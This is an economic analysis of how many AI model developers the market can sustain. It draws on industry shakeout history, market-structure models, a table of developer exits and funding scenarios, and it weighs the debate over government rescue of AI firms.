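A new version of a product can also attract new firms and then drive many of them out. The cord tyre lasted much longer than the fabric tyre, and 249 firms entered the industry as it spread between 1917 and 1922. Cord tyres then took over the whole market, and more than 56% of those entrants survived less than five years. The laser industry took much longer to shrink. Surgeons, factories and laboratories needed different lasers, and the number of producers rose for 35 years before falling by half in the next ten. If AI customers need many different models, dozens of developers could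 coexist, but a general model that does every job well enough would remove the need for specialised ones.

Firms may also stay in a market too long. *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014) fits a model to the penicillin industry. In the model, firms enter early to discourage rivals, then stay in the hope that others will quit first. An AI developer could likewise rationally keep losing money for years, because the last few left could charge more.

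### How many dot-com companies lasted

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) found in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* that 48% of the firms in their sample were still operating in 2004, though many people assume that nearly all dot-com companies failed. People who claim that half of dot-coms lasted five years usually cite the published version from 2007.

The three economists started from 1,142 requests for money that a single venture fund received between 1998 and 2002. They kept the 788 internet businesses that had launched a website with something to sell. A firm counted as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service in 2004. About 378 firms, or 48%, survived by that definition. Counting the 57 acquired survivors as failures lowers the rate to 41%. If the acquired firms still count as survivors but the 205 internet businesses that never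 launched are added as failures, the rate is 38%. Measured by age, 53% of firms lasted five years.

Only about a tenth of the companies in the sample had received venture capital, though VentureBeat's *only half of bubble era companies out of business* describes them all as having done so. Companies that had raised private money were no more likely to survive than the rest, and the amount they raised made no difference. One reason may be that venture investors pushed companies to "get big fast", which suited few internet businesses.

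About 14% of dot-com firms closed each year. Carmakers left the industry at 15% a year in the 1900s, television makers at 15% in the early 1950s, and penicillin makers at about 6%. Shareholders lost heavily in the internet crash, but firms closed at an ordinary rate for such a young industry.

The dot-com survival rate is only a partial guide to AI, because a developer with long computing contracts cannot wait out a slump as cheaply as a small website could. It is a better guide to small laboratories that build on other people's models than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

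### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

Economists normally expect a larger market to have room for more firms. John Sutton identified an exception in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compares 20 food and drink markets in six countries. If customers respond to advertising or research, a firm in a growing market can gain by spending more on either, and its rivals have to follow. The extra revenue then pays for higher spending per firm rather than more firms. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) tested the idea on other data and found support for most of its predictions.

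The number of developers a market can carry is roughly

$$N=\frac{gR}{F}$$

R is the combined revenue of all developers, g is the share left after paying to answer customers' requests and sell the service, and F is what each developer must spend per year to keep its model competitive. The table assumes that g is 60% and rounds down.

| Total revenue a year | $15 billion each | $30 billion each | $60 billion each |
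|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 4 developers | 2 | 1 |
| $240 billion | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| $480 billion | 19 | 9 | 4 |

A market four times as large could support 19 developers instead of 4 if each developer's costs stayed at $15 billion, but it would still support 4 if those costs quadrupled too.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $118 billion. Anthropic probably spends about $30 billion a year on research computing at the third-quarter rate, assuming research still takes about three-quarters of its computing bill, as it did in the first half. On these rough numbers, the two companies' current revenue can just about support two developers, which fits accounts that show one near break-even and the other losing heavily. Google is not bound by this limit because it pays for its models partly from its other business.

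A standard model of contests explains how the number of firms can stop depending on the size of the market. Suppose developers compete for a sum M, and one that spends twice as much as a rival wins 2^γ times as many customers. With N equal developers, each earns M/N and finds it best to spend γM(N–1)/N². It covers that spending only if

$$N\le\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\qquad(\gamma>1)$$

The limit does not depend on M. If a developer that spends twice as much as its rival wins 2.4 times as many customers, γ is 1.25 and at most five developers can survive. If it wins four times as many, γ is 2 and at most two can survive. If customers respond so weakly to spending that γ is 1 or less, this limit does not apply.

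Nobody has measured γ for AI. Frontier models lose most of their market share to rivals within a year, which suggests that customers who want the best model respond strongly to quality. Many other customers only need a cheap model that is good enough. There could therefore be very few frontier developers and many other developers behind them.

A market can also be too small for competition to start. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers and their demand for energy, and finds that only one remains when potential revenue is too low.

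### What has happened to developers since 2023

The table covers 17 prominent developers, as of early December 2026.

| Developer | Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaicML | July 2023 | The data company Databricks bought it | Owned by a larger firm |
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff | Stripped of staff |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team | Stripped of staff |
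| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired its founders and licensed its technology | Stripped of staff |
| 01.AI | Early 2025 | It stopped training the largest models | Retired from large models |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | January 2026 | Both listed in Hong Kong | Independent |
| xAI | February 2026 | SpaceX bought it, then listed its own shares in June | Owned by a larger firm |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun | April to June 2026 | Each raised $1 billion or more | Independent |
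| Safe Superintelligence | July 2026 | Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion | Independent |
| Mistral | September 2026 | It raised €3 billion at a value above €21 billion | Independent |
| Aleph Alpha | September 2026 | It signed a merger with Cohere | Retired from frontier models, merging |
| Cohere | September 2026 | The merged company will keep its name | Independent |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | It listed in New York | Independent |
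| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | It put off its listing until 2027 | Independent |

Ten of the 17 remain independent. If all 17 had existed since mid-2023, about 14% would have dropped out each year, the same rate as for dot-com firms. The match is partly luck, because the list is short, some firms are younger, and the dot-com study counted acquired companies as survivors. But these exits happened while money was plentiful, so the rate in a slump is more likely to be higher than lower.

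None of the 17 simply went bankrupt. In the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, a larger company hired the people it wanted and paid for a licence to the technology. The original company kept its name and some customers, but lost the team that built its models. Counts of closures don't include this kind of exit.

Consolidation is also speeding up among AI companies more widely. AI start-ups bought 195 others between January and early October 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Dina, 2026, *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years*). Most of the companies bought were not model developers.

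#### The Cohere merger and Safe Superintelligence

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells models that companies and governments can run on their own computers. Its revenue was $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The German company Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and had moved from frontier models to software that connects AI with customers' systems, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). The two companies have agreed to merge, but regulators still need to approve the deal.

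The reported value of $20 billion is about 83 times Cohere's revenue, while Anthropic was valued at 22 times its annualized revenue at the close of its first trading day. Buyers are apparently paying for something besides current revenue. Cohere (2026) advertises safeguards for "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own data and AI systems. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million and will supply computing from its own cloud business. Deutscher reports that a group of investors backed by the Canadian government might add $3 billion, but the group had not committed that money when the companies signed.

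Safe Superintelligence has survived without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 to develop a safe superintelligence without releasing products along the way, according to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元* reports that it has no plans to sell AI products in the near future, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a model might be close. The $7 billion it has raised in total would last about three and a half years if it spent $2 billion a year. Its survival so far shows that investors believe in its founder, but not whether customers would buy its products.

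### What keeps developers alive and what removes them

A developer can copy an existing model cheaply by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify, and training it on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, projects that by 2030 a frontier training run will cost $18–38 billion, while matching the previous frontier will cost about $5 million. The frontier run would then cost 3,600 to 7,600 times as much, up from about 40 times in 2026.

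These figures come from a scenario analysis, so they are much less certain than the accounts. If they are roughly right, hundreds of organizations could afford to train a good model, but they would struggle to charge much for it because any customer could use a similar one. Cheap copies also give a frontier developer less time to earn its money back. To recover the cost of an $18 billion training run in a year, it must earn $1.5 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. If copies arrive after six months, it must earn $3 billion a month.

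Openness can help an established developer's rivals. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a rival enters only if it expects to win over the business that builds on the established developer's model and to earn enough to cover its entry cost. The more open the established developer is, the more attractive the rival becomes to that business. A low early price makes the rival less attractive, because it encourages use, and the established developer learns from that use how to serve the business better.

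Specialists can avoid the most expensive competition, which is over general models. Black Forest Labs in Germany makes image models, and Cohere concentrates on companies that cannot send their data to an American cloud. This strategy works only while general models do the job worse or customers have a legal or political reason to refuse them. Legal and political reasons seem to offer more durable protection, since they do not depend on the specialist keeping up technically.

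Developers with a rich parent, such as Google, Meta or DeepSeek (which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund), can lose money for as long as the parent allows. But a parent can also decide that it would earn more by renting its computers to others. SpaceX owns xAI but rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and Matsuoka describes Meta and xAI as "former AI labs" that resell capacity they bought before memory chips became expensive. That description is premature, since both still release their own models, but renting out capacity is tempting whenever computing is scarce.

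The same scarcity lets chip and cloud companies influence which developers survive. Safe Superintelligence had relied mostly on Google's chips. 余 reports that Nvidia invested in the laboratory and gave it roughly ten times as much computing, and that in return the laboratory moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips and gave Nvidia unusual access to its secret research. Developers without such a sponsor have to bid for the remaining computing capacity. Frost and colleagues found that the largest AI firms, especially American and Chinese ones, are expanding into several layers of the supply chain, so more of a developer's suppliers are also its competitors.

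Long contracts are the main danger for the biggest developers. Matsuoka estimates that new data centres will stay solvent only if demand for AI output roughly doubles every year for four years and customers keep paying premium prices for closed models. A price war could hurt developers even if use kept growing fast.

Delaying a new model is expensive. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average almost $6 billion a month, and most of that falls due whether or not it has a new model to sell. According to Huxiu, the heads of two leading laboratories jointly called in September 2026 for slower frontier development. If all developers slowed down together, each could spend less on the next model, and the leaders would lose fewer customers to one another. If only the most cautious slowed down, they would pay the same bills while rivals took their customers. A slowdown by the leaders would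 also give low-cost rivals time to catch up.

### The case that the business itself is ending

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that no independent developer has a lasting business, however many competitors there are. A foundation model is a large general model that other products build on. The paper covers events up to 9 March 2026.

Grogan estimates that training cost about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Each step brought a smaller improvement than the last. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's best reasoning model, at a reported cost of under $6 million. That summer OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial computing than GPT-4.5. Grogan concludes that training at great scale "is not a durable competitive moat", since others can reach the same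 ability more cheaply.

Grogan blames circular financing by cloud companies for the high valuations, which stock-market investors have no reason to accept. Customers can change model suppliers in an afternoon, but moving their stored data between clouds takes months. He expects the profit to go to cloud companies and to firms with private data, close links to customers' work and a record of reliability, much as steelmakers and grain traders profited from railways.

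Events since March have contradicted much of this argument. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, by Grogan's own figure, to about $80 billion by October 2026, although free models were available throughout. It made an operating profit in the second quarter, whereas in Grogan's account costs always exceed revenue. When its shares began trading on the stock market, investors valued the company at about four times its private valuation in February, though few of the shares were for sale.

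The $6 million is also a poor measure of the cost of competing. It covers only the final training run of the base model for DeepSeek's reasoning model, and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips. A laboratory that copies a leader's published methods avoids the cost of finding out what doesn't work. Developers can spend less on one stage of training, as GPT-5 shows, but they moved that money into later stages and into running the models. Anthropic's computing bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

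Grogan makes a stronger case about where profits may settle. Developers now sell programming tools and business services, the kinds of products he expects to be profitable, and their success there may owe more to those products than to the underlying models. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and its growth slowed in the third quarter. The best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by some months, so developers can charge for being ahead but must keep spending to stay there. Grogan's argument is most convincing for developers that have neither leading models nor low prices.

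### Four outcomes in three scenarios

A model developer can survive as an independent company, as part of a larger firm, or with state support. Customers may hardly notice a takeover, but shareholders could lose almost everything, and lenders may be repaid in full if the new owner takes on the debt. State support usually protects the service and the jobs first.

The table gives the most likely outcome for six kinds of developer. These are judgements based on the evidence above.

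| Kind of developer | Funding continues | Funding tightens | Funding stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near break-even with heavy contracts (Anthropic) | Independent | Independent, growing more slowly | Independent if suppliers renegotiate |
| Large and losing heavily (OpenAI) | Independent | Independent at a lower value | Under a supplier's control, or state help |
| Part of a rich company (Google, Meta) | Owned | Owned | Owned, with smaller budgets |
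| No product yet (Safe Superintelligence) | Independent | Bought, or stripped of staff | Bought or closed |
| National or specialist (Mistral, Cohere) | Independent | Independent, with more state money | Kept alive by a state, or bought |
| Cheap open-weight (DeepSeek) | Independent | Independent | Kept by a parent or a state |

If funding continues, the developers most at risk are those that spend far more than a specialist but cannot match the leaders. Sutton's argument applies most strongly here, because plentiful money lets the leaders raise the cost of competing. Larger firms can also afford to hire away a rival's best people, and the three hiring deals of 2024 took place during a boom. About five to seven frontier developers could last in this scenario, counting Google and Meta and allowing for one or two in China.

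In the second scenario investors still provide money, but at lower valuations and with more conditions. Interest rates had already begun to push investors in this direction in September 2026, when the Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a point and the ten-year government bond yield was 5.27%, Huxiu reports. Existing shareholders would take the first loss. If OpenAI raised $100 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in November, which includes the new money, it would give up 8% of the company. At half that valuation it would give up 16%. It could accept that much dilution once or twice, but not every year. Laboratories without products would suffer more, because they have no revenue to show sceptical investors. Three to five frontier developers might remain.

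If funding stops, good companies suffer along with bad ones. Goldfarb and colleagues explain why with a model in which venture firms know which strategy their companies follow, but the investors who supply the money see only that many companies have failed. Those investors cannot tell whether the next fund will make better choices, so they withhold money from all funds. New commitments to internet venture funds fell 98%, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The decline was not immediate, since venture firms still raised $16.5 billion in the six months after the stock market peaked.

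OpenAI is the most exposed of the large developers in this scenario. Its adjusted costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $10 billion, so without outside money it would have to cut costs by just over half, even if it lost no customers. It could train less, limit free use and show more advertisements, but it would still owe suppliers under its contracts. Anthropic's revenue almost covers its current costs, and its risk comes from the much larger bill that begins in late 2027. Both would lose revenue from start-ups that pay them with investors' money.

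The suppliers would then have to accept a loss or take control of the developer. A cloud company that is owed billions may prefer to turn the debt into shares, because a bankruptcy would also wipe out its existing stake and leave its data centres idle. Two to four frontier developers could survive, most of them owned by larger companies. Small laboratories that train cheaply and owe little might do better than richer ones, since dot-com firms without venture money did no worse than those with it.

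### The dispute over government rescue

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that she had chosen the word badly. Sam Altman wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out firms that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

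A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for a different kind of help: extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit would reduce the cost of building whether or not the company is in trouble, while a guarantee costs the government nothing until the company fails. Altman defended the distinction, but both would make it easier to build more than customers will pay for.

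Sacks's argument is strongest when one developer fails for reasons of its own. Its customers could move to another developer within weeks, and its data centres would find new tenants as long as computing was scarce. The argument is weaker if all developers lose their funding together, because the other developers would be in trouble too and the losses would reach lenders and chipmakers. The government would then face pressure to help the banks and insurers, which it could do without saving any developer.

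The expectation of a rescue does harm even if no rescue happens. Suppose lenders charge a risky company 11 percentage points above the government's rate to cover expected losses. If they believed the government would step in half the time, they would need only 5.5 points, saving the company $550 million a year on $10 billion of debt. The company would borrow more, and taxpayers would carry a risk that nobody had voted to take on. Officials therefore have good reason to deny in advance that they would help. Lenders may not believe them, because the government's incentives change once a failure is under way.

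Supporters of a rescue could appeal to national security. Grogan describes governments taking control of AI as they did of nuclear technology and encryption, but his reasoning weakens the case for saving a company, because a government that holds a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer has gone out of business. He also recounts how the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A developer that relies on the government to rescue it may have to accept the government's terms.

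Smaller countries have a stronger reason to support their model developers. The United States would still have several if it lost one, but Canada and Germany have few, and a closure could leave their ministries dependent on foreign suppliers. Supporting these developers also costs less, since the $3 billion under discussion for Cohere is less than OpenAI loses in a month.

The car industry is the clearest case of a shakeout, and it also provides a precedent for rescue. Of the three American firms that dominated the industry in 1930, Chrysler needed federal loan guarantees in 1979, and both Chrysler and General Motors went through bankruptcy with government money in 2009. The old shareholders lost nearly everything, but the factories kept working and the government recovered most of what it had spent. A similar rescue would be harder for a model developer, because a car factory keeps most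 of its value through a few months of bankruptcy, while a frontier model loses most of its market within a year and its researchers can leave immediately.
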